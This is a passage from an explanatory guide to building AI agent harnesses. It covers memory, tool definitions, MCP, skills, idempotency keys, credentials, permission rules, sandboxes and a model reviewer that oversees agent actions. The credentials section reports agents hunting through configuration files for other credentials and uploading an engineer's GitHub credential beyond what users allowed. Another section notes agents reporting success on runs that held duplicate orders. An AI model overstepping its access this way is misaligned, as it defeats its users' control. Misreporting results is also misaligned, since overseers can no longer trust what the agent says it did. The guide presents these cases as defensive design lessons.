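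Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% and costs by up to 19%. None of these changes in the success rate was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned the package tool uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. But the extra instructions led them to run more tests and read more files, and overviews of the project did not help them find relevant code sooner. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) likewise detected no gain in correctness on three Python projects, though its sample could have missed an improvement of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. Giving agents a selection of the context did reduce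 wasted runs of the full test suite.

Both experiments used Python, a language models handle well, and measured only whether the code worked. A file can still be useful if it states a rule that the model can't infer and the tests don't check, such as a house style. For the same reason, a note about the user's allergy helps the meal assistant more than a page of general advice on cooking rice, which mostly adds tokens.

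### Recalling a conversation and acting on it

Most evidence about memory in conversational assistants comes from tests of recall. LoCoMo, a widely used test, consists of questions about long, AI-generated conversations between fictional speakers. *Mem0* (2025), the paper behind a memory product, reports that its methods outperformed all existing memory systems on four types of question.

Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) challenged the need for a memory product like Mem0, which competes with Letta's own. Letta put the benchmark's conversations in a file and let an agent based on GPT-4o mini search it repeatedly before answering. The agent scored 74.0%, against the 68.5% that Mem0 had reported for its best version. Letta's explanation is that models have been trained extensively on file tools and can keep rephrasing a search until it works.

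The result is some evidence for keeping the original text, but it doesn't show that keywords beat embeddings, because Letta's software had also embedded the file and the agent had to begin with a search by meaning. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) also supports keeping the original text. In its controlled comparison, unaltered passages from long conversations beat facts that a model had extracted from them. But the paper also quotes a score of 92.3% on LoCoMo from EverMemOS, a heavily optimized system that does extract facts. Developers produced these scores with their own set-ups, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking the products.

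An agent also has to act on what it recalls. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) built tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance in which a user states a fact in one session and the agent needs it in a later one. For example, the user and the agent agree on a partial refund, and the agent must later issue exactly that amount. In the hardest version, the user changes the fact before the agent needs it. The table shows the range of success across the three areas on these changed facts, with GPT-4.1 mini. The costs in the table come from the simplest customer support tasks.

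| Memory | Success on changed facts | Cost per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0.46 |
| All earlier sessions in the context | 95–100% | $1.26 |
| Store of facts, with new values overwriting old ones | 75–100% | $0.66 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 70–100% | $0.95 |
| Store of facts plus embedding search | 50–80% | $1.11 |
| Embedding search over earlier sessions | 35–70% | $0.73 |

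The tasks were impossible without memory. Embedding search did worst of the five designs because it returned old and new values together, with nothing to indicate which was current. Adding embedding search to the store of facts made the store less reliable, because the search brought back values that the store had already replaced. Upgrading from keyword search to embeddings had raised success by 10 to 25 percentage points, but embeddings couldn't identify which value was current.

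The summaries did surprisingly well, given how often compaction loses a user's constraints. These histories were only a few sessions long and contained few facts, so there was much less to lose. Including everything also took few tokens because the histories were short, but it would take more with each new session.

Even when the embedding search returned the correct new value, the agent acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the automatic check sometimes missed values the agent had reformatted.

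### Facts that have changed

An outdated fact can cause errors even when the model also has the current one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer fact. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact lowered accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and in every new error the model gave the outdated answer.

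The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Many of the outdated answers were true in the real world and the "current" ones were invented, so the models may have been answering from their training. Training gives a model no such reason to favour a user's old address over their new one. Still, the larger model did much better, and removing the outdated statement solved the problem for both models.

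That remedy requires the software to recognize that a fact is outdated, which is hard when nobody says so. For example, a user might tell the meal assistant that they cook for four every evening, then mention months later that both children have left for university. The second remark doesn't explicitly contradict the first, but the assistant should now order less food. *PACMI* (2026) points out that similarity can't solve this, because an outdated memory may still be highly relevant to the request.

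*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 such cases in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, with three questions for each. In one case, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The first question is whether the user still commutes by bike. The second assumes so and requests a maintenance plan for the daily ride. The third requests a commuting plan for the week. The best model answered only 55.2% of all questions correctly. The models often accepted a false assumption in the question, even when they could retrieve the newer information. The tests included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the weakness was not limited to small models, though later models may do better.

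### Mistakes that repeat themselves

Some agents store their own past work as examples for later tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent tends to copy a stored example when the new task resembles the old one. This is useful if the example was right, but if it was wrong, the agent repeats the mistake and the harness may store the result as another example.

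They compared four rules for adding examples to memory, mostly with GPT-4o mini. The table shows how often each of three agents succeeded.

| What the agent stores | Querying health records | Planning a car's path | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed starting set | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model judges good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
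| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that added nothing to memory. The strict rule worked best, but it relied on an answer key, which a deployed agent seldom has. Using the model's judgement instead gave mixed results. It nearly doubled success on the health records, but the driving agent did worse with it than with the fixed set. A coding agent can use its tests to decide what to store, and the meal assistant could wait until the user says they liked the dish.

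A general rule drawn from past attempts can spread a mistake further than one bad example. If the assistant concludes from a single complaint that the user dislikes spicy food, it will stop suggesting spicy dishes, and the mild dinners that follow will seem to confirm the rule. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They tested three models on household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments, and measured success on new tasks after ten rounds of learning.

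Averaged over all nine combinations, agents that stored only records of past attempts succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored only the rules and summaries drawn from those attempts and 49.3% for agents that stored both. The best design succeeded 59.9% of the time. It kept the records, wrote new guidance for each task when it seemed useful, and discarded the guidance afterwards. In a direct comparison on the household tasks, keeping the guidance cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7%, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

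The title overstates the case against memory, since a plain ReAct agent with no memory averaged about 41%, less than any of these designs. The evidence for error reproduction is also indirect. The experiments show that storing rules can hurt, and the researchers found links between earlier and later faulty rules, but they did not establish that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

How long a mistake lasts may depend on its type. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that false preferences persisted longest with one small model, while false plans persisted longest with another. The false preferences survived mainly because they stayed in memory, but the false plans also changed what users asked next.

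### Correcting and deleting

The simplest way to correct a fact is to overwrite it, which worked well in Mishra and Mishra's tests. But overwriting loses the history, which can still be useful. If the user moves house, the assistant needs the new address for deliveries and may need the old one to trace a missing order. *PACMI* therefore argues for preserving old memories and recording which ones depend on which, so that a change to one can prompt a check of the others. Poikarayil and colleagues similarly suggest marking old facts as inactive. Ordinary code in the meal assistant could then send only active facts to the model.

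Deletion rules have to suit the kind of memory. Xiong and colleagues removed examples that the agent seldom retrieved or that had led to poor results. Together with selective storage, this raised the success rate by an average of 10 percentage points compared with storing everything. The same rule would be dangerous for facts about a user, because an allergy note might go unused for months before it matters.

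Deleting a note also doesn't undo its effects. A mistaken rule may have shaped attempts that the agent stored as examples, and those examples remain after the rule is deleted. If a user asks the meal assistant to forget a medical condition, the harness has to delete every copy, whether in the notes, their embeddings, any summaries or the saved conversations. Hermes, which keeps every old session searchable, could otherwise retrieve the condition from a transcript after deleting it from memory.

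## Tools: how the interface shapes what the agent can do

The meal assistant can have the nut allergy in its context and still buy the wrong groceries, because the model can reach the shop only through an ordering tool. It receives a short definition of the tool and writes a request to match. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a tool into four parts: a name, a description, a schema and an implementation.

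### One call from definition to result

The schema lists the tool's arguments in a machine-readable form, including each one's type and whether it is required. The implementation is the code that runs when the tool is called. The model receives everything except the implementation, so if a tool's name and description are unclear, the model can fail to call it or call an unsuitable one instead, even if the tool's code is flawless.

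The model then writes a tool call, as in the earlier trace of the loop. The harness checks that the tool exists, that the arguments fit the schema, and that the agent has permission. It then runs the implementation and returns the result to the model as text.

Harnesses differ in how they validate calls. Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes repairs small errors, for example by converting the text "42" into the number 42, because its developers had seen open models make this mistake. Mistral Vibe parses each shell command to check its structure before running it. But a well-formed call can still be wrong, such as an order for 40 limes instead of 4.

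### A bad definition and a better one

Here is a poor definition of the ordering tool:

```
{"name": "order",
 "description": "Execute order.",
 "input_schema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "user":  {"type": "string"},
     "items": {"type": "string"},
     "date":  {"type": "string"}}}}
```

The model could reasonably send "4 limes" for "Friday", and the shop might deliver four packs of four. It could also leave out the date altogether, since the schema doesn't require any of the fields. A better definition, with line breaks added to the longer text, might be:

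```
{"name": "order_groceries",
 "description": "Buys groceries from the shop and charges the
    user's card. Use only once the recipe is settled. Orders
    everything on the list or nothing. Returns the order number,
    total price and delivery date, or the reason nothing was
    ordered and the nearest products in stock.",
 "input_schema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "lines": {
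       "type": "array",
       "items": {
         "type": "object",
         "properties": {
           "product": {"type": "string",
             "description": "Name and pack size,
                e.g. 'limes, pack of 4'"},
           "packs": {"type": "integer",
             "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5}},
         "required": ["product", "packs"]}},
     "delivery_date": {"type": "string",
       "description": "YYYY-MM-DD, e.g. 2026-12-07"}},
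   "required": ["lines", "delivery_date"]}}
```

| Change | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| A more specific name | Confusing the tool with another one, such as a tool for ordering takeaways |
| A description of what the tool does and when to use it | Placing an order just to find out a price |
| A description of the result | Assuming after a refusal that part of the order is on its way |
| Separate fields for the product and the number of packs | Receiving 16 limes instead of 4 |
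| A maximum of five packs | Ordering 40 packs instead of 4 |
| A date format with an example | Sending "7/12", which could be in July or December |
| Required fields | Ordering without a delivery date |
| No `user` field | Charging the wrong account, since the harness already knows who the user is |

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends describing a tool as if to a new colleague, including conventions that regular users take for granted. It also recommends unambiguous argument names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. Removing an argument is a stronger safeguard than renaming it, because the model can't fill in a field that doesn't exist.

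A schema can specify which values are valid but not how people normally combine them. In a support system, for example, an urgent ticket might need full contact details while a feature request needs none. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a feature that lets developers add sample calls to a tool's definition. In the company's internal tests, this raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. The samples use tokens, so they make more sense for a form with a dozen optional fields than for this ordering tool.

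### Designing for a model

The agent-computer interface is the set of commands, formats and results a model uses to work with software. Rombaut credits the idea to the 2024 paper on SWE-agent by Yang and colleagues, who gave a coding agent custom shell commands for working with a project's files. They showed that the design of these commands affected the agent's performance.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion that year while building its own agent for SWE-bench, and spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. One tool accepted relative file paths, which are only correct from a particular folder, and the model made mistakes after moving to another folder. The developers then required absolute paths, which give the full location from the top of the file system. These are slightly longer to write, but the model no longer had to keep track of its current folder, and it used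 the tool without errors.

Developers still disagree about how much error a tool should tolerate in the model's input. To edit a file by replacement, the model has to reproduce the old text, and it may get a space or a line break wrong. A tolerant tool can accept the edit anyway, but it risks changing the wrong passage. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode tries nine increasingly loose ways of matching the text, and Gemini CLI can ask a model to repair a failed edit. Mistral Vibe, by contrast, replaced its older search-and-replace tool between April and July 2026 with one that requires an exact match. Barbaste and colleagues interpret this change as a sign that stronger models need less help. OpenCode and Aider vary their editing tools to suit the model.

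A tool's output needs to be designed as carefully as its arguments. A conventional program can easily go through a whole address book, but when an agent receives every contact, each one takes up space in its context. Anthropic therefore recommends a tool that searches contacts over one that lists them. It also recommends returning names rather than long technical identifiers, which models handle less reliably.

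Shortening a result can remove something the agent needs later. In one of Anthropic's examples, a tool for the messaging service Slack returns 206 tokens in its detailed format and 72 in its concise one. The concise format omits the identifier needed to fetch further replies, so an argument lets the model choose between the two. Claude Code caps tool results at 25,000 tokens by default.

Error messages are results too. When the shop refused a single lime, the meal assistant could recover because the reply included the nearest product in stock. If the reply had been only "Error 422", the model would have had to guess whether the problem was the lime, the onion or the date.

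### Tests of tool descriptions

Wang and colleagues altered the wording of tool descriptions and measured how this changed which tools models selected. The largest effects came from whether the description explained what the tool was for (11.6%) and whether it was accurate (8.8%). When several tools did the same job, models chose the one whose description met the study's standard 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%.

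This measures selection, which is only the first step towards completing a task. It also means a supplier can attract more calls by improving a tool's description without improving the tool.

Arcade, a company that sells tools for agents, built two versions of the same interface and tested them with 14 models. One had generic names, no descriptions and text fields for everything, while the other had clear names, format hints and lists of permitted values. Two of the weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano, scored 62% and 49% with the vague version, and both scored 100% with the clear one. Few developers would publish an interface as bare as the vague version, so the usual gain is probably smaller.

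A tool's description can easily become inaccurate as the tool changes. The description of OpenCode's editing tool states that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that enforces this. The warning may still encourage the model to read files before editing them, but developers can't rely on it as a safeguard.

Builders can also edit a tool's description to correct a habit they discover only by watching the agent work. When Anthropic launched Claude's web search, the model kept adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results. Anthropic fixed this by changing the description.

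### The cost of too many tools

Anthropic describes an agent connected to five workplace services with 58 tools in total. The tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user's first request. Slack's 11 tools account for 21,000 of those tokens, so the size of the definitions matters as well as their number.

In the earlier example of a task with 50 calls, these definitions would add 2.75 million input tokens. Prompt caching would reduce their cost to the equivalent of about 338,000 tokens at the normal price. Without the definitions, the whole task cost the equivalent of 388,000 tokens, so adding them would nearly double the cost.

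More tools also give an agent more chances to pick the wrong one, especially when their names are similar, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, Claude's choices start to get worse at 30 to 50 tools.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had a success rate 2 to 5 percentage points lower on benchmarks including SWE-Lancer with all 40 or so built-in tools than with a core set of 13. With the full set, it ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and made unnecessary calls. The smaller set also cut the average response time by 400 milliseconds. GitHub kept the other tools in four groups that the model can open when it needs them.

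Loading tools on demand extends this idea. With Anthropic's tool search, the developer marks most tools as deferred, which keeps their definitions out of the context. The model starts with a search tool and a few frequently used ones. When it needs another tool, it searches the names, descriptions and arguments of the deferred tools. The interface then adds the matching definitions, at most five by default, to the conversation instead of the start of the prompt, so the cache remains valid.

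In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this cut the initial context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Accuracy on the company's internal tests with large tool libraries rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Both models date from 2025, and the stronger one gained much less, so current models may gain even less accuracy, but the token savings don't depend on the model's ability.

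Tool search can also fail. Arcade tested Anthropic's tool search with 4,000 tools and reported that it found the right one only about 60% of the time, though Arcade sells a competing product and few agents have that many tools. A model can't choose a tool that the search has missed, and the model may not search at all if nothing in its context suggests that a suitable tool exists. Anthropic therefore recommends listing the available tool categories in the system prompt.

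GitHub reduces this risk by having the harness search before the model does. The harness compares an embedding of the user's request with embeddings of all the tools, then loads the closest matches. In GitHub's benchmarks, the right tool was already visible 94.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% when a model preselected the tools and 69% with a fixed list. Embeddings suit this task better than searching code, where coding harnesses mostly avoid them, because a request and a tool description are both ordinary prose.

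Harnesses also differ in when they defer tools. Codex defers tools from outside services by default. Hermes defers them only when their definitions would fill more than 10% of the context window, replacing them with three tools for searching, describing and calling the deferred ones. The meal assistant has only two tools, so it doesn't need to defer any. Anthropic considers ordinary tool calling a better fit for fewer than ten tools.

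### Many narrow tools or one general tool

A builder can also define fewer tools by making each one do more. Anthropic suggests replacing separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event with one that finds a free time and schedules a meeting. At the extreme, a single tool runs any command or program the model writes.

The 13 coding agents Rombaut examines give the model between 0 and 37 tools, but every agent that lets the model work independently can read, search, edit and run code. The number of tools therefore mostly reflects how the builder divided up the same abilities.

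The software company Vercel made an especially large cut to the tools of its internal agent, d0, which answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. In *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*, Qu describes the original version as fragile, slow and in constant need of maintenance. Vercel removed most of the code and gave the model one tool, which runs shell commands. The model uses it to run the same standard programs a developer would use to look through the files that define the company's data.

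ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) describes a Vercel agent that had 18 specialized tools and a success rate of 80%. After Vercel removed most of the tools, the agent succeeded 100% of the time, ran 3.5 times as fast, and used 37% fewer tokens and 42% fewer steps. Those success rates could come from as few as five test questions, in which case the improvement would be one extra correct answer. Vercel also removed much of the prompting and context management, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer tools.

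Vercel's *How to build agents with filesystems and bash* reports a similar benefit for an agent that summarizes sales calls. After Vercel replaced most of the agent's custom tools with shell commands, the summaries improved and the cost fell from about $1.00 to $0.25 per call. Vercel's explanation is that models are trained on huge amounts of code, including examples of people moving between folders and searching files, so shell commands are more familiar to them than custom tools.

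This may also explain why custom commands seem less important for coding agents than they did in 2024. The later mini-SWE-agent has only a shell, and its developers report SWE-bench Verified scores in the same range as far larger harnesses. A shell can therefore be enough, but these scores don't show that it is better, because they come from different models and dates.

Code execution also lets results pass from one tool to another without going through the model. Anthropic's example is a request to find which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the model receives more than 2,000 expense items and has to add them up. With code execution, it writes a short program that fetches the expenses, compares the totals with the budgets and prints only the names and amounts of those who overspent. On complex research tasks, this method cut average token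 use from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on one internal test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark.

The drawback is that the model doesn't see what the program discards. If one expense report is in euros and the rest are in dollars, a model reading the items might notice, but the program would just add the numbers. The program also depends on the exact format of each result, so the tool's description needs to specify it.

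| | Many narrow tools | A command line or code execution |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Only what the builder anticipated | Anything the environment allows |
| Context used by definitions | Grows with each tool | Small |
| Combining several steps | Each result usually passes through the model | One program can do it all |
| Checking a request | The schema covers each argument | The harness has to interpret a command or program |
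| Reviewing what happened | Each call has a clear purpose | The reviewer has to understand the code |
| Limiting harm | The builder can allow or block each tool | Depends mainly on the sandbox and access rights |

The last three rows show why few production harnesses rely on a shell alone. Claude Code has one, but its system prompt tells the model to use a dedicated tool where one exists, because this makes the work easier for the user to follow. Vercel gave d0 read-only access to the company's data warehouse, so a badly written query could return a wrong answer but couldn't change the data.

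A meal assistant could combine the two approaches. It could use a short program to compare prices for the 40 ingredients in a week of dinners and keep only the cheapest option for each. It should then buy them through a narrow tool with a fixed set of arguments, because a mistake would cost money.

### The Model Context Protocol

Without a shared standard, each harness needs its own connector for each service. Five harnesses and 20 services could require 100 connectors. With a common protocol, each harness and each service needs only one implementation, for a total of 25.

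The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used standard of this kind. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 (*An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, 2025). A service offers its tools through a program called an MCP server, and the harness contains an MCP client. The client fetches the names, descriptions and schemas of the server's tools, and the harness gives them to the model. When the model writes a tool call, the client sends it to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. A grocery shop with an MCP server could therefore serve many meal assistants without writing code for each one.

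MCP standardizes this exchange, but it doesn't guarantee that the tools are well designed. Anyone can publish a server. Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 servers and found repeated tool names in 73%, incorrect explanations of arguments in 3,449 (nearly a third), and missing descriptions of the result in 3,093. Some harnesses, including Mistral Vibe, add the server's name to each tool's name, which distinguishes the tools when two servers both offer one called `search`.

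MCP also doesn't guarantee that the model receives everything the server sends. *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026) studies how agent frameworks change tool results after receiving them. It cites a 2025 bug report that LangChain's MCP adapter ignored the field for structured data. If a shop returned an order's total price in that field, the meal assistant would never receive it. A proposal for the specification to clarify the visibility of tool results closed in May 2026 without being adopted. A builder therefore has to check the text that reaches the model as well as the server's response.

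Of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied in July 2026, eight support MCP, to varying extents. Besides tools, the protocol covers resources, which are data the agent can read, and prompts, which are reusable templates, but many harnesses implement only the tools. Pi's developers reject MCP on principle. They recommend writing ordinary command-line programs with a file of instructions, so that the agent can read the instructions and run the programs through its shell.

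### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of work. Its `SKILL.md` file contains a name, a description and the instructions, and the folder can also include scripts and other files. For the meal assistant, a skill for packed lunches might explain which dishes keep well without a fridge and include a script for scaling quantities. MCP connects an agent to a separate program, whereas a skill consists of files the agent can read directly. A skill can also explain how to use the tools on an MCP server.

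Nine of the eleven harnesses support skills, and eight of those nine initially load only basic information, such as the name and description. The model gets the full instructions when it chooses the skill or the user asks for it. As with deferred tools, this saves context, but the model may overlook a skill whose description doesn't match the request.

In April, skills and MCP were tied at six of eight harnesses. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that skills have since overtaken MCP, but the two are still tied among those eight. The lead comes entirely from Pi, one of three harnesses added to the study in July, so it is weak evidence of a wider shift. Most of the systems are also coding agents, which can easily read files and run scripts. Skills would be harder to use in an assistant without a file system or a shell.

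The skill format standardizes how a harness finds and loads skills. It doesn't guarantee that the instructions are correct, that the model will follow them, or that the necessary programs are installed. OpenClaw addresses missing programs by letting authors list a skill's requirements and hiding the skill when they aren't met.

Good instructions can greatly improve an agent's success rate. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) tested a small and a large model on 40 tasks, with three runs of each. The small model succeeded in 26.7% of runs without a skill and 42.5% with the original one. Loading only part of the skill gave 34.2%, and a structured rewrite gave 29.2%. With so few tasks, the margins of error overlap, so it's uncertain which shorter version works better. But if shortening a skill doesn't reduce the cost, as the title states, a builder has little reason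 to risk losing a useful instruction.

Descriptions may need less work than the instructions. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) studied a commercial system that had to choose between skills, including some it tended to confuse. Having a model rewrite the skill descriptions once achieved most of the available improvement, leaving little for further rounds of optimization to add.

Agents have also begun to write their own skills. Hermes creates and revises them after completing tasks, while Gemini CLI leaves suggested changes for the user to review, as it does with memories. A faulty skill can lead an agent to repeat a mistake, just as a faulty memory can. If the meal assistant wrote a packed-lunch skill after one successful order of peanut noodles, it might recommend the noodles to a later user with a nut allergy.

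## Actions with consequences: permissions, isolation and untrusted text

A user can ignore an agent's recommendation for peanut noodles, but if the agent orders them, that costs money and the noodles arrive at the user's home. The standard diagram doesn't show this difference. It uses the same kind of arrow to connect the agent to a weather service and to a payment service, and the model uses the same kind of tool call for both.

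### Reading, writing and undoing

Huyen (2025) divides an agent's actions into read-only actions, which let it perceive its environment, and write actions, which let it change it. In *Agents*, Willison (2025) connects these with the sensors and actuators of the classical description. The builder also needs to know whether a write action can be undone.

| Meal assistant's action | Type | If it was a mistake |
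|---|---|---|
| Search for recipes | Read | Search again |
| Save a recipe as a favourite | Reversible write | Remove it |
| Order groceries | Write, reversible for a while | Cancel before the shop packs the order |
| Email the menu to guests | Irreversible write | Send a correction |

Reading can have consequences too. An agent that reads a user's bank transactions puts private information into its context, and a later tool call could send it to someone else. Even a web search reveals the query to whoever runs the search engine.

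An MCP server can label each tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, and the harness can use these labels to decide which calls need approval. But the server's publisher writes the labels, and no central authority checks them.

### The order that arrived twice

Suppose the meal assistant orders an onion and a pack of four limes, and the request times out. The order may never have reached the shop, the shop may have accepted it but its reply got lost, or the order may still be waiting in a queue. The model receives the same "Request timed out" message in all three cases.

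If the assistant immediately repeats the order, the user gets two deliveries in the second and third cases. Checking the list of orders first solves the second case. In the third, the list is still empty, so the assistant orders again, and a minute later the shop processes the original request as well.

A unique request key, also called an idempotency key, prevents this. The harness attaches the key to the order and sends the same key with every retry:

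```
{"name": "order_groceries",
 "arguments": {
   "lines": [{"product": "onion", "packs": 1},
             {"product": "limes, pack of 4", "packs": 1}],
   "delivery_date": "2026-12-07"},
 "request_key": "order-7f3a91"}
```

The shop records the key when it first processes the order. If another request arrives with the same key, the shop returns the original order number instead of creating a second order. The assistant can therefore retry until it gets a reply, even if it doesn't know which of the three cases it is in.

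In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how much this helps. He simulated six services, including billing, email and software deployment, made particular requests fail in controlled ways, and counted the actions each service had actually carried out. The table shows how often four models caused a duplicate, first when only a few actions accepted keys and then when all of them did.

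| What happened to the request | Few actions accept keys | All actions accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The request timed out, then took effect later | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Stronger models almost solve the first problem by themselves. Six of the best current models checked before retrying, so they caused duplicates in only 0.5% of these cases. But they caused duplicates in 56% of the cases where the request took effect later.

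Li proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicate requests. If the original request was lost, the agent has to send it again at some point to complete the task, say after five minutes. If the request was merely delayed by ten minutes, everything the agent can observe in the first five minutes is the same, so it sends the request again and causes a duplicate.

Waiting works if the builder knows the longest possible delay. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour gave the right result in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. With keys, 92% of runs gave the right result in under a minute.

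The remaining duplicates came from models that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the retry. None of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. The harness should therefore create the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) does this by combining the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. The time window lets a user place the same order again next week. But a retry just after the window ends would get a new key, so it is safer to store one key for each intended order.

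Builders also need to check whether their software libraries silently retry failed requests. Libraries that did so lowered the share of correct runs from 72% to 50%. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so builders can't rely on the agent's final message to detect the problem.

### Whose authority the agent uses

A tool call is only a request. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) separates the action a model proposes from the action its host program authorizes. The harness carries out the action with a credential, such as the user's login or a company's service account, and the service receiving the request usually can't tell whether the user wanted the action.

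Suppose a company runs the meal assistant for thousands of customers through one account at the shop. A user asks the assistant to cancel order 5512, which belongs to someone else. The account has permission to cancel any order, so the shop complies. Security researchers would call the assistant a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate power on behalf of someone who isn't entitled to it. If each user had a separate credential, the shop would refuse the request.

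Credentials should also be narrow because agents tend to use whatever access they have. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials, and another that uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster. Both agents were trying to finish their tasks and went further than the user would have allowed, with no attacker involved.

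The usual remedy is least privilege, which means granting only the access the task needs. The meal assistant's credential could be limited to one shop, one customer and £10 a day. The shop would enforce these limits even if the model, the harness and the user all made mistakes. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lists the risks of credentials that software forwards to other services and old credentials that still work after being revoked. The harness can add the credential after the model has written the tool call, so the model doesn't need to receive it.

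### What runs, what asks and what the harness refuses

Harnesses control actions in four main ways:

- **Fixed rules** compare each tool call with a list of patterns, then allow it, refuse it or ask the user.
- **A model reviewer** judges whether an action is safe and whether the user authorized it.
- **Human approval** pauses the agent until the user accepts or rejects the action.
- **An operating-system sandbox** limits which files and networks a program can reach while it runs.

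The first three control whether an action starts. A sandbox limits the damage a running action can do, so it can help even when a harmless-looking command turns out to be harmful.

Codex uses all four. Its rules might allow `git status`, which only displays information, and require approval for `git push`, which publishes code. When a command needs approval, Codex can send it to a reviewing model, and Codex blocks the command if that model takes too long or gives an unreadable answer. On Linux, its sandbox makes the file system read-only except for chosen folders and can cut off the network.

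Other harnesses make very different choices, as the source-code study by Barbaste and colleagues shows.

| Harness | How it decides what runs | Operating-system sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Rules, a model reviewer and the user | Built in |
| Claude Code | Rules, a model reviewer and the user | Optional |
| Gemini CLI | Four modes, from read-only planning to approving everything | Built in |
| Mistral Vibe | Patterns for commands and files, then the user | None |
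| OpenCode | Allows most actions within the project and asks about files outside it | None |
| Hermes | Lists of dangerous commands, with an optional model reviewer | None of its own, but it can run commands in a container |
| Pi | Runs every tool call unless the user installs an extension | None |

Developers who leave out a sandbox may still have considered safety. Hermes refuses twelve kinds of catastrophic command, such as erasing a disk, even if the user has turned off approval prompts. OpenCode analyses the structure of each command, so a user who chooses to always allow `git commit` doesn't also allow every other git command. Pi's developers argue that a partial sandbox could mislead users into relying on it. They leave isolation to the user, which is reasonable for experts but risky for anyone who installs Pi without reading its security documentation.

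Sandboxes are also more useful for coding agents than for many others, because most of a coding agent's work happens in files on one computer, where the operating system can contain it. But the meal assistant's purchases happen on the shop's servers. A sandbox could stop the assistant from contacting any other website, but it couldn't distinguish an order for one pack of limes from an order for forty.

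### A model as the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a model reviewer. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. Later versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode sorts actions by their possible consequences. Reading and searching files need no review. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the reviewer unless a narrow rule already allows them.

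The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations because a persuasive one could sway the reviewer, and the results because they may contain hostile text. But without the results, if the agent cancels a job by number, the reviewer can't check whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

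The reviewer checks actions in two stages. In Anthropic's tests, a quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reasons about the flagged actions, which reduced the false alarm rate to 0.4%. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

The complete system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize overwriting its history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be considerably higher or lower.

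### How carefully people approve

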